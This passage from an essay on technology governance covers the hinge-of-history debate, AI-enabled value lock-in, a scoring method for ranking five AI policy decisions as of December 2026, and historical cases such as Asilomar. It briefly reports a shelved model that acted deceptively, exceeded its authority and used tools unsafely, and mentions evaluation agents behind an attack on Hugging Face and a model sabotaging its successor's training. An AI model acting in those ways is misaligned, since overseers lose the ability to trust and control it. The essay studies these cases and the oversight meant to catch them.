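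Public claims that a decision is closed deserve suspicion. A company that wants its plug to become the standard has an incentive to announce that it has already won, because fleets that believe the announcement will buy that plug. Signed contracts are better evidence than press releases. Opponents can also mislead by insisting that nothing is settled when the factories are already under construction.

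An estimate of how quickly a choice is closing also helps an adviser decide when to give advice. Suppose the choice has a 3% chance of closing each month. The chance that it is still open is about 83% after six months and 58% after 18 (0.97¹⁸). An adviser who could finish a rough paper in six months or a thorough one in 18 should choose the rough one if it would be more than about 70% as useful.

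### Whether the present is unusually influential

People who want to improve the distant future face the same problem on a much larger scale, because they have to choose between spending their money now and saving it for others to spend later. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that humanity was living through the "hinge of history", a uniquely important period. William MacAskill, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), proposed a way to test this. He defined a time's influence as how much good one could expect to do by spending one more unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. If a donor would rather give that unit to people working in 2100 than to people working today, the donor thinks 2100 is more influential.

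MacAskill's definition of an influential time depends on what people know. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity but had no way to find this out, and says this person lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. An adviser faces the same situation at the early end of Collingridge's dilemma, when the choice is open but nobody knows which option to recommend.

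The case for saving starts with compound interest. At a real return of 5% a year, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. Spending now would have to be exceptionally effective to beat that, and MacAskill gave two reasons to doubt that it is.

One reason to doubt that we live at a decisive moment is the low base rate. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence favouring the claim by a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, while the arguments about AI and extinction are informal. He adds that if a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people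 who conclude that they live at the decisive moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

The other reason is that knowledge and moral understanding have improved over time. MacAskill thinks an educated European in 1600 should have passed any charitable money on to us, because that person knew nothing of most risks to humanity's survival and accepted slavery as natural. He makes a similar comparison with 1920 and 1970. Since this trend will probably continue, he expects later people to spend money better than we can.

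He concedes that today's economic growth is unusual. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would reach an implausible 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore end, and critical inventions are more likely to come while it lasts. This is a reason to think the most influential time may be within the next few thousand years, but not a reason to choose this century in particular.

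Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had tested a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive partly because humanity might not survive. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives to have an astronomical number of descendants, so under it there would be no urgency about preventing extinction.

Without that assumption the base rate changes a great deal. If N is the number of future people in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion, which was for a future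 of a trillion trillion people. Getting from one in 77,000 to one in ten would still take evidence that favours the claim by about 8,600 to one, so Mogensen's correction makes the claim much easier to believe but does not establish it.

He also found the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending, although both work by influencing later people. Mogensen also argues that the trend supports saving only if spending has improved more than investing. If a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1970 and does 2 today, whether spent directly or invested, the rising trend gives no reason to wait.

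Most analysts of technology governance can avoid the hardest part of this debate, which is comparing the present with all other times. To show how people exaggerate the importance of their own time, MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser who urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because "this is the one moment in ten thousand ages". Yet Qin did unify China in 221 BC, with very long-lasting effects. Li Si had no basis for comparing his moment with all others, but he seems to have been right that the choice was open and would not stay open. A foundation that has to spend its money within ten years needs to judge only whether choices are open and how long they will stay open, by comparing the decisions it expects in that period.

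### Whether AI could make choices permanent

Even the most durable political arrangements have eventually changed, because rulers die, successors reinterpret their instructions, officials disobey, foreign rivals invade, and new technologies upset the balance of power. In his 2020 paper, MacAskill described the "value lock-in" view, which he associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, advanced AI could end the pattern of change and let whoever controlled it set the course of the future indefinitely. He thought the arguments for it were too weak to overcome the low base rate.

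MacAskill later went further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. He argued that there is a realistic chance that events in the near future will have effects that last indefinitely, and that AI is a main reason. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had made much of the technical case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022).

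They address the usual causes of change in turn. Someone first writes down the goals or laws to be preserved. AI systems that reliably follow them can then replace the police, soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Software doesn't age, and many copies can check one another for errors, so the goals need not drift as they would between human generations. If one power, or a group of powers bound by an agreement, is strong enough to prevent outside interference, rivals can't overturn the arrangement. Once few important technologies are left to invent, new inventions are unlikely to upset it either.

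This account is consistent with MacAskill's earlier paper, in which he argued only that the hinge-of-history claim was unlikely to be true. But it weakens the case for saving. Money that grows for 200 years is useful only if important choices are still open when it is spent. If the chance of those choices closing is the same every year, a chance of about 4.8% cancels out a 5% return. At 1% a year, there would still be a 13% chance that the choices were open after two centuries, and saving would remain attractive. MacAskill's 2020 paper also counted the annual risk of lock-in, but as part of the discount rate rather than as part of how influential a time is.

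The weakest part of the argument for permanence is that so many conditions must hold at once. Five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance of holding, would all hold only about 17% of the time. The real conditions are probably not independent, since a government with overwhelming AI power might secure several at once, so the true figure could be higher. The AI systems must also follow the intended goals for a very long time, and nobody has shown how to ensure that. Nobody can test a claim about permanence within a human lifetime, so an analyst can at most check whether the conditions for it are developing.

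A weaker form of lock-in could happen without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back to users, and then learn from text that those users have influenced. Qiu and colleagues found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in real conversations after OpenAI released new versions of its GPT language model. This fits their hypothesis, but changes in who was using the models, or what for, could also have caused the drops.

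AI could instead reopen some choices. Many organisations keep old software because rewriting it costs too much, and a system that rewrites it cheaply would remove that barrier. AI could also make it cheaper to redesign a factory or to revise regulations written for one type of machine. Cheaper engineering would weaken ordinary lock-in, which depends on the cost of switching, but not the lock-in MacAskill describes, which depends on somebody's power to prevent a switch.

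When a government wants AI systems to enforce its laws, the practical signs that the decision is still open are much the same as for reactors. An analyst can check whether the authorisation has an expiry date, whether people outside the government can switch the systems off, and whether the government is still training human officials who could take over the work. If that training ends, the government may still have the legal right to reverse the decision many years after it has lost the staff to do so.

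## Ranking decisions, with AI in 2026 as the example

An adviser with one free month has to pick one decision to work on, so the analyst needs a way to rank decisions using the estimates of effect, irreversibility and openness.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start from a state of affairs, meaning a lasting feature of the world that makes it better or worse. Its significance is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is the share of that duration that a particular decision accounts for. The value of the decision is the product of the three:

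V = S × P × C, where C = (P − P₀) / P

P is the expected duration of the state if someone makes the decision, and P₀ is its expected duration otherwise. Multiplying out gives V = S × (P − P₀), the value per year times the expected number of extra years.

Suppose the better charging plug is worth €40 million a year to drivers and would stay in use for 15 years if the transport ministry required it. Without the requirement, there is a 50% chance that carmakers would choose it anyway, so its expected duration is 7.5 years. Contingency is therefore 0.5, and the ministry's decision is worth €40 million × 15 × 0.5 = €300 million.

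Separating the factors shows why two decisions with the same estimated value can differ in how reliable the estimate is. A one-year subsidy worth €300 million that nobody else would have paid has the same value as the plug standard, but its value depends on a forecast for a single year. The standard's value depends on a guess about how carmakers would behave over 15 years, which is much easier to get wrong.

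### A shorter score for advisers

An adviser can use a simpler score:

score = D × I × O

D is the counterfactual difference over the chosen period, I is the chance that nobody can undo the choice, and O is the chance that the choice is still open when the adviser can act.

D plays the same role as the product of significance, persistence and contingency. To keep the factors separate, the analyst should estimate D as if nobody would ever reverse the decision. A forecast of persistence normally already accounts for the chance of reversal, so multiplying it by I would discount the decision twice for the same risk.

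Openness is the main addition to the three-factor framework, which gives the plug standard the same value the day before the ministry signs and the day after. That suits a historian, or a philosopher comparing causes, but an adviser needs to know whether the decision can still be influenced.

The score omits the cost of undoing a decision, so it is too low for decisions that are expensive to reverse. In the earlier example of the wrong plug, the expected loss was about €370 million when the chance of agreeing on a change was 90%. Of that, €60 million came from cases in which nobody could change the plug, and the rest was the cost of changing it. The score would include only the €60 million. Where repairs are expensive, the analyst should use the full expected loss instead of D × I.

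### Errors in scoring

Many people rate each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, because a committee can agree on a rating more easily than on a probability, but the resulting ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose each step in the rating for effect covers one percentage point of risk, and each step in the ratings for the two chances covers 20 points. One decision has an effect of 1.9 points, a 50% chance of being irreversible and a 50% chance of being open. Its ratings are 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 18. A second decision has an effect of 0.05 points and a 90% chance of each, so its ratings are 1, 5 and 5, which multiply to 25. The second ranks higher, although its true product is 0.04 and the first's is 0.475.

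The lowest rating causes this error because it covers everything from nearly one point down to almost nothing. A scale on which each step means ten times as much would separate those cases, but its ratings are logarithms, so the analyst should add them instead of multiplying them. On that scale, ratings of 1 and 5 represent the same overall value as ratings of 3 and 3, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9. Rough estimates in real units, such as "between 0.3 and 3 points", avoid both problems and show how uncertain the analyst is.

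Multiplying averages can also mislead if the factors rise and fall together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, publishing its weights makes a difference of 4 points and has a 90% chance of being irreversible. If it is not, the figures are 0.4 points and 10%. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 1.82, but multiplying the average difference by the average chance gives only 1.1. The analyst should score each case before averaging.

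Replaceability is easy to count twice. The 1.2 points for Developer A's publication already account for the 0.7 chance that a rival would publish anyway. If a scoring sheet has a separate line for contingency or "would someone else do it?", an analyst who fills it in multiplies by 0.3 again and gets 0.36, less than a third of the correct score. This mistake distorts rankings because it lowers scores most for decisions that rivals could easily copy, while a decision with a replaceability of 0.1 loses only another tenth of its score.

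### Five decisions, as of December 2026

#### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes acted beyond its authority. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI had been trying to make its models less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

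OpenAI's management decides whether to release the model. The company's own test results evidently influenced its decision not to, while competition and customers push toward release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays a company statement that more models would follow soon, so management could face the same decision again if a successor has the same faults.

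At the end of September, OpenAI could still release the model it had shelved at any time. If it sold access and kept the weights, it could also withdraw the model later, but it couldn't undo any harm users had done in the meantime.

It may be better to rank the decision to use a model internally than the decision to release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, long before any release. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor. Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of testing, but the July attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, since the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI's evaluations.

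#### Mistral's Large 4 weights

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that Mistral, a French AI company, opened a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October and promised to release the weights on 27 October. Mistral published them on 29 October. The decision is closed because nobody can recall published weights.

Mistral's management made the choice. Its customers want a model they can run on their own machines, and in September its investors put in €3 billion, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The European Commission also has some influence, because the EU's AI Act does not exempt open models that pose a "systemic risk" from its obligations. Mistral's documents did not make clear whether Large 4 falls into that class.

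Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it, which can remove refusals. The better reason to think the release changed little is that similar models were already available. Mistral's chart of results from a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws shows Large 4 at 51% and two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 57% and 56%.

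An adviser had about three weeks to object, and the model changed during that time. Further training raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested the preview in early October would have judged a weaker model than the one Mistral published.

The decisions still open are how the EU classifies the model, whom Mistral lets sell it as a service (which requires a separate licence), and whether Mistral publishes the weights of its next model.

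#### American licences for H200 chips

The H200 is an Nvidia AI chip, now two generations old. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. The conditions include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

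Records that a House committee released in November show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese processors, had not let them into China. On 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

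The US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia can therefore each stop a sale. An analyst who measured the effect of American policy by the number of licences would overstate that effect several times over.

Many people influence the American decision. The licensing policy followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Congress is now trying to take over part of the decision. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, describes a bill that would let Congress block licences and notes that Republican leaders have a reason to act before Democrats take control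 of both chambers in January 2027.

Washington can revoke a licence until the chips leave, but it cannot get them back once they arrive. Refusing to sell may also be hard to reverse, for the same reason as a ban on servicing ASML's machines, if Huang is right that it strengthens Chinese competitors. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds the opposite view, that selling the chips would boost China's chip industry.

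#### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to supervise the work. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but no law enforces it.

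The companies decide what the promises mean in practice. The White House influences the companies, partly through a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and partly because it could replace the promises with rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering making the Accord legally binding. On the day of the signing, however, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

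On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

Any company could abandon the Accord tomorrow, but the habits it creates could last longer. Auditors will build their methods around the first standards, and a later law might copy them. Those standards and the choice of auditors are still open for about eight weeks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is still reasonable.

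#### Outside evaluators inside laboratories

In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. Six researchers received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

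On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to act as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the assessors as credible partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Each laboratory's management decides which evaluators to admit and on what terms. Rival laboratories influence that choice by example, and evaluators can influence it by refusing poor terms. A laboratory could end its arrangement at any time, though evaluators who are free to publish could make that embarrassing. It is still undecided what terms other companies will offer, how many evaluators there will be, and whether anyone will give them the power to stop a release, which they now lack. The number matters because reading internal documents takes time. Global Security Mag's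 *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

### An illustrative ranking

Suppose the outcome for all five decisions is an incident before the end of 2031 in which an AI system, through misuse or by exceeding its instructions, kills more than a hundred people. D is the number of percentage points by which a decision could raise or lower the chance of that incident. I refers to whichever option is hardest to reverse. All the inputs below are invented to illustrate the method.

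| Decision, as of early December 2026 | D (points) | I: chance nobody can undo it | O: chance it is still open | Score | Score if one input is wrong by a factor of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 licences | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 to 1.20 |
| Terms for outside evaluators | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.54 |
| Standards under the Accord | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
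| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Release of Large 4 weights | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The H200 figure assumes that licences would make a 3-point difference if the chips flowed freely, and that there is a one in three chance Beijing lets them in. The Accord gets a smaller D than the evaluators because the two overlap. OpenAI presents its agreements with assessors as a way of keeping its promises under the Accord, so crediting both with the full effect would count the same work twice.

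The three-factor framework gives D for Large 4 by multiplying significance, persistence and contingency. Suppose the weights add 0.5 points of risk a year for two years, until better open models replace them, and that similar open models would have added 80% of that risk anyway. Significance is then 0.5, persistence 2 and contingency 0.2, so D is 0.2 points. On 6 October, with perhaps a 50% chance that Mistral could still be persuaded to wait, the score would have been 0.10, enough for third place in the table. Publication on 29 October left D unchanged but reduced the score to zero.

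### Which rankings survive

The last column of the table shows the effect of one input being three times too high or too low, with chances capped at 100%. An error of that size can make any of the top four decisions swap places with a neighbour, but cannot move it past two others. For instance, the H200 licences stay above the Accord, and the evaluators stay above GPT-6.1 Astra. Seven of the ten possible pairs keep their order.

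The ranking can change more when the scores for two decisions are wrong at once. If one score is three times too high and another is three times too low, only five pairs of decisions keep their order. These are the four pairs that include Large 4 and the pair that ranks the H200 above GPT-6.1 Astra. If all three inputs for a decision can be wrong together, even the H200 and Astra can switch places, since the H200's score could be as low as 0.015 and Astra's as high as 0.36. A factor of three is not an extreme error for inputs like these.

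Only Large 4's last place stays the same under every change, and it depends on a dated event rather than a guess. An analyst should therefore check openness first, because it can take only an afternoon to settle from contracts, deadlines and release notes. Refining D may take months and still leave the factor of three. The top four are best reported as a group, with the H200 licences probably near the top.

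Errors shared by all the decisions don't change their ranking, as with the two advisers working on the same rule. An analyst who overstates the danger of AI in general by a factor of ten still ranks the decisions in the same order.

### What would change the order

If Beijing admitted the H200s freely, D for the licences would rise to 3 and the score to 1.2. If Congress wrote firm limits into the annual defence bill, the chance that the matter was still open might fall to 0.2 and the score to 0.10, below the evaluators' score. The pivotal decision would then have been the vote in Congress, and an adviser who had kept visiting the Commerce Department would have been dealing with the wrong institution.

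Protective measures are weaker when they are easy to undo. The evaluators score low on I because a laboratory can withdraw their access. A contract or law that made this difficult could raise I from 0.2 to 0.6 and the score to 0.54, above the H200's. Legal force would do the same for the Accord, raising its score to 0.24. The Accord's score will probably fall in February if nothing else changes, because the companies will have adopted their standards. If the chance of reopening them were then 0.2, the score would be 0.02.

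GPT-6.1 Astra could move furthest in the ranking if the decision were defined differently. Suppose the analyst ranked OpenAI's internal use of the model instead of its release, with a D of 1.5, a 0.3 chance that nobody could undo the damage, and a 0.5 chance that the company had not already settled the matter. The score would rise from 0.04 to about 0.23, putting it second. Because internal use is harder for outsiders to see, a list compiled from news reports will tend to miss it.

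### Where views of AI risk change the answer

People who worry most about losing control of AI systems would give the evaluators a much larger D, since outsiders with access might catch a dangerous model before it is widely used. With a D of 3 for the evaluators and 0.5 for the H200, the evaluators score 0.54 and the H200 scores 0.20. People who worry most about criminals and terrorists would have put Large 4 at the top in October. If they thought its release added a full point of risk, its score on 6 October would have been 0.50. Mistral's chart is evidence against their view, because stronger open models were already available, but they could reply that each new model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to remove.

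Those who see rivalry between the United States and China as the main danger would rank the H200 licences first. This is also the decision where a ranking hides the deepest disagreement. Huang and Amodei could both give the licences a D of 3 and still offer Congress opposite advice, because D measures the size of the difference and not its direction. The analyst therefore has to record the direction separately, along with their confidence in it. For the H200, the direction may be the least certain input.

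People who mainly fear that a few companies will control AI might count the release of Large 4 as a success. Those who expect AI to cause little serious harm may accept the whole ranking and still conclude that none of the five decisions deserves a meeting.

### When nobody can move an important decision

A high score in the table does not mean that an adviser should work on the decision, because the score helps measure importance but not tractability or neglectedness. MacAskill and colleagues connect their framework to these three criteria, which are an older way of choosing between problems. Importance is the benefit of making more progress on a problem, tractability is how much progress a unit of work brings, and neglectedness is the inverse of the work people have already done.

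The analyst can add them by multiplying the score by the change in probability that the adviser's work would cause. Nvidia, its competitors, two governments and much of Congress are already fighting over the H200, so one more expert might shift the American choice by 0.1 percentage points, which gives 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004. Far fewer people probably work on the details of the companies' minimum standards, and someone who knows auditing might raise the chance of a good standard by 5 percentage points. That gives 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, which is ten times as much, although the decision itself scores only a fifth as high.

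Some decisions are worth following even for people who are unlikely to affect them. A European adviser, for example, has little hope of influencing Beijing's policy on chip imports, but needs to follow it because it is the baseline for judging the American licences.

A judgement that nobody can change a decision may also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 Congress dropped from its defence bill a proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, after Huang had met the president. In November 2026 Nvidia's board temporarily removed Huang over a scandal about his relationship with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence, and on 1 December he conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Business Times reports that the leaders of both Republican majorities now expect or favour new limits. Someone who had written off the issue a year earlier and had no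 draft ready would have had a few weeks to prepare one before this year's defence bill passed.

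## How well pivotal decisions have been recognised in advance

Nobody can check the ranking of the five AI decisions until 2031, but researchers can check older judgements by comparing what people thought mattered at the time with what turned out to matter.

### How diplomats rated their own cables

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can know an event's historical significance while it is happening, because its significance depends on later events. Even an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything that had happened so far could not know it. *Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested his argument on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department exchanged with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979.

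Risi and colleagues measured a cable's later importance by whether it appeared in the State Department's official record of American foreign policy, which historians compile decades after the events. The record includes 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,100. They measured how important a cable seemed when a diplomat wrote it by scoring 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether its author had marked it for the president or the secretary of state.

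The diplomats' markings were informative, and eight of the ten highest-scoring cables dealt with major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But important cables became much harder to pick out as the number of unimportant ones grew. Risi and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected cables that the historians also chose) with recall (the share of the historians' cables that the method selected). A perfect score is 1. The markings scored 0.86 when there was one unimportant cable for each important one, 0.33 when there were 50, and 0.05 on the whole archive.

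Risi and colleagues then approximated the ideal chronicler with a machine-learning model that used the text of the cables and the information attached to them. They trained it on cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on about 322,000 from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. The last row of the table combines their two sets of results.

| Method | Cables selected | Historians also chose | Precision | Recall |
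|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 2% | 10% |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 14% | 16% |
| Either method | 938 | 41 | 4% | 24% |

A cable selected by the diplomats' markings was about 42 times as likely as a random one to enter the official record, but important cables were so rare that 98% of those selections were false alarms. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), the historian Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, blames such false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present".

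The model made fewer false alarms but still missed 141 of the 168 cables. It gave a low rating to one that was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The department treated it as an administrative matter, but historians later saw it as part of the history of gay rights. An analyst who names an outcome first avoids some such errors, because the outcome stays the same when historians' interests change. The other half of Danto's argument still applies, because a decision's effect on any outcome also depends on later events.

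The official record is an imperfect benchmark. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it reflects the subjective judgement of a few historians. Historians can also be wrong. *Predicting The Past* (2026) describes a claim that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had ceased to matter by 1940, which archive discoveries contradict by showing that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades afterwards. A cable can also matter to historians without recording a choice that changed anything. The study therefore tests whether people recognise importance, which is necessary but not sufficient for recognising a pivotal decision.

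Message volume is no better a guide. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) searched the same archive for sudden bursts of cables on one subject. The biggest burst, about visas, reflected how officials labelled their cables rather than any historical event.

### Forecasts of politics decades ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has asked experts for explicit forecasts since the 1980s. Most of the forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered one to five years. Specialists struggled to beat either well-informed people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates of change.

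Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored a smaller set of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, the longest of which ran to 2022. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, a change occurred in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

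The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage there.

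These results come from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. Still, the results suggest that an analyst should check experts' records subject by subject. A specialist in chip manufacturing may be able to forecast which firms will still hold a chokepoint in ten years, but the analyst has little reason to expect the same person to foresee a scandal that removes a chief executive.

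Near misses are harder to handle because they are part of the evidence about what a decision could have changed. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed tended to say they had almost been right. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much less inclined to say they had almost been wrong.

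The later study similarly found that forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile counted more times the Cold War had nearly become a nuclear war, and gave higher odds of a future one. Those who counted fewer near misses had better scores by 2022, but only because no nuclear war had happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. A good forecasting record on rare disasters may therefore mean only that none has happened yet.

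Analysts can limit this bias by deciding what counts as a near miss before looking at the cases. For example, they might require that a participant had the authority to act differently, seriously considered it, and left a record of this at the time. They should apply the same rule to cases that count against their own theory.

### Asilomar and what it left out

The best-known case of early recognition in technology involves recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Biologists raised concerns about it in 1973. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and they did.

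About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists. They graded experiments by risk, matched precautions to each grade and kept the most dangerous experiments off-limits, according to an account republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), one of the four non-scientists recalls that his job was to warn the scientists of the severe penalties society would impose if an engineered organism escaped and did harm.

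The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA settled how laboratories would work and partly settled who would write the rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health adopted guidelines for the research it funded. Congress considered several bills on the subject over the next two years and passed none.

Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference object most to what was not on its agenda. The conference concentrated on biohazards, although an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1973, had discussed the social and ethical implications of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Much of the public also saw recombinant DNA as a step towards altering human beings, as press reports quoted in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* indicate. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups took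 no part. The omissions come close to what Bachrach and Baratz call non-decisions, because people had already raised the issues that the organisers set aside.

The Asilomar conference also left out biological weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the threat that recombinant DNA might be used to develop them one of the most significant but under-studied aspects of the meeting, and connects it with the absence of the biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against such weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

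Whether Asilomar was pivotal depends on which outcome is considered. The conference probably had little effect on whether a laboratory caused an epidemic. The authorities relaxed the guidelines within a few years and no such epidemic followed. Evilutionary Biologist's 2008 blog post *Asilomar '75*, citing an essay by Berg, says that many scientists' fears proved unfounded. The conference could have had a much larger effect on who governs genetic engineering. The scientists recognised in time that a decision was coming, but they seem to have been wrong about which of its consequences would matter most.

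### Attention that came too soon

Weather modification attracted attention decades before anyone could do much of it. Researchers at General Electric made snow fall from a cloud in 1946 by dropping dry ice into it, and in the 1950s American officials discussed weather control as a possible weapon to rival the atomic bomb. From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes. When this became public, governments negotiated a treaty against hostile environmental modification, which took effect in 1978. The treaty's examples of prohibited effects include earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in climate, which no army is known to be able to produce deliberately. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council still found no convincing proof that deliberate weather modification worked. Later experiments have shown that seeding can add some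 snow in certain mountain clouds.

The treaty took little effort, though, and could become useful if a country tries to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so adopting it early did little harm.

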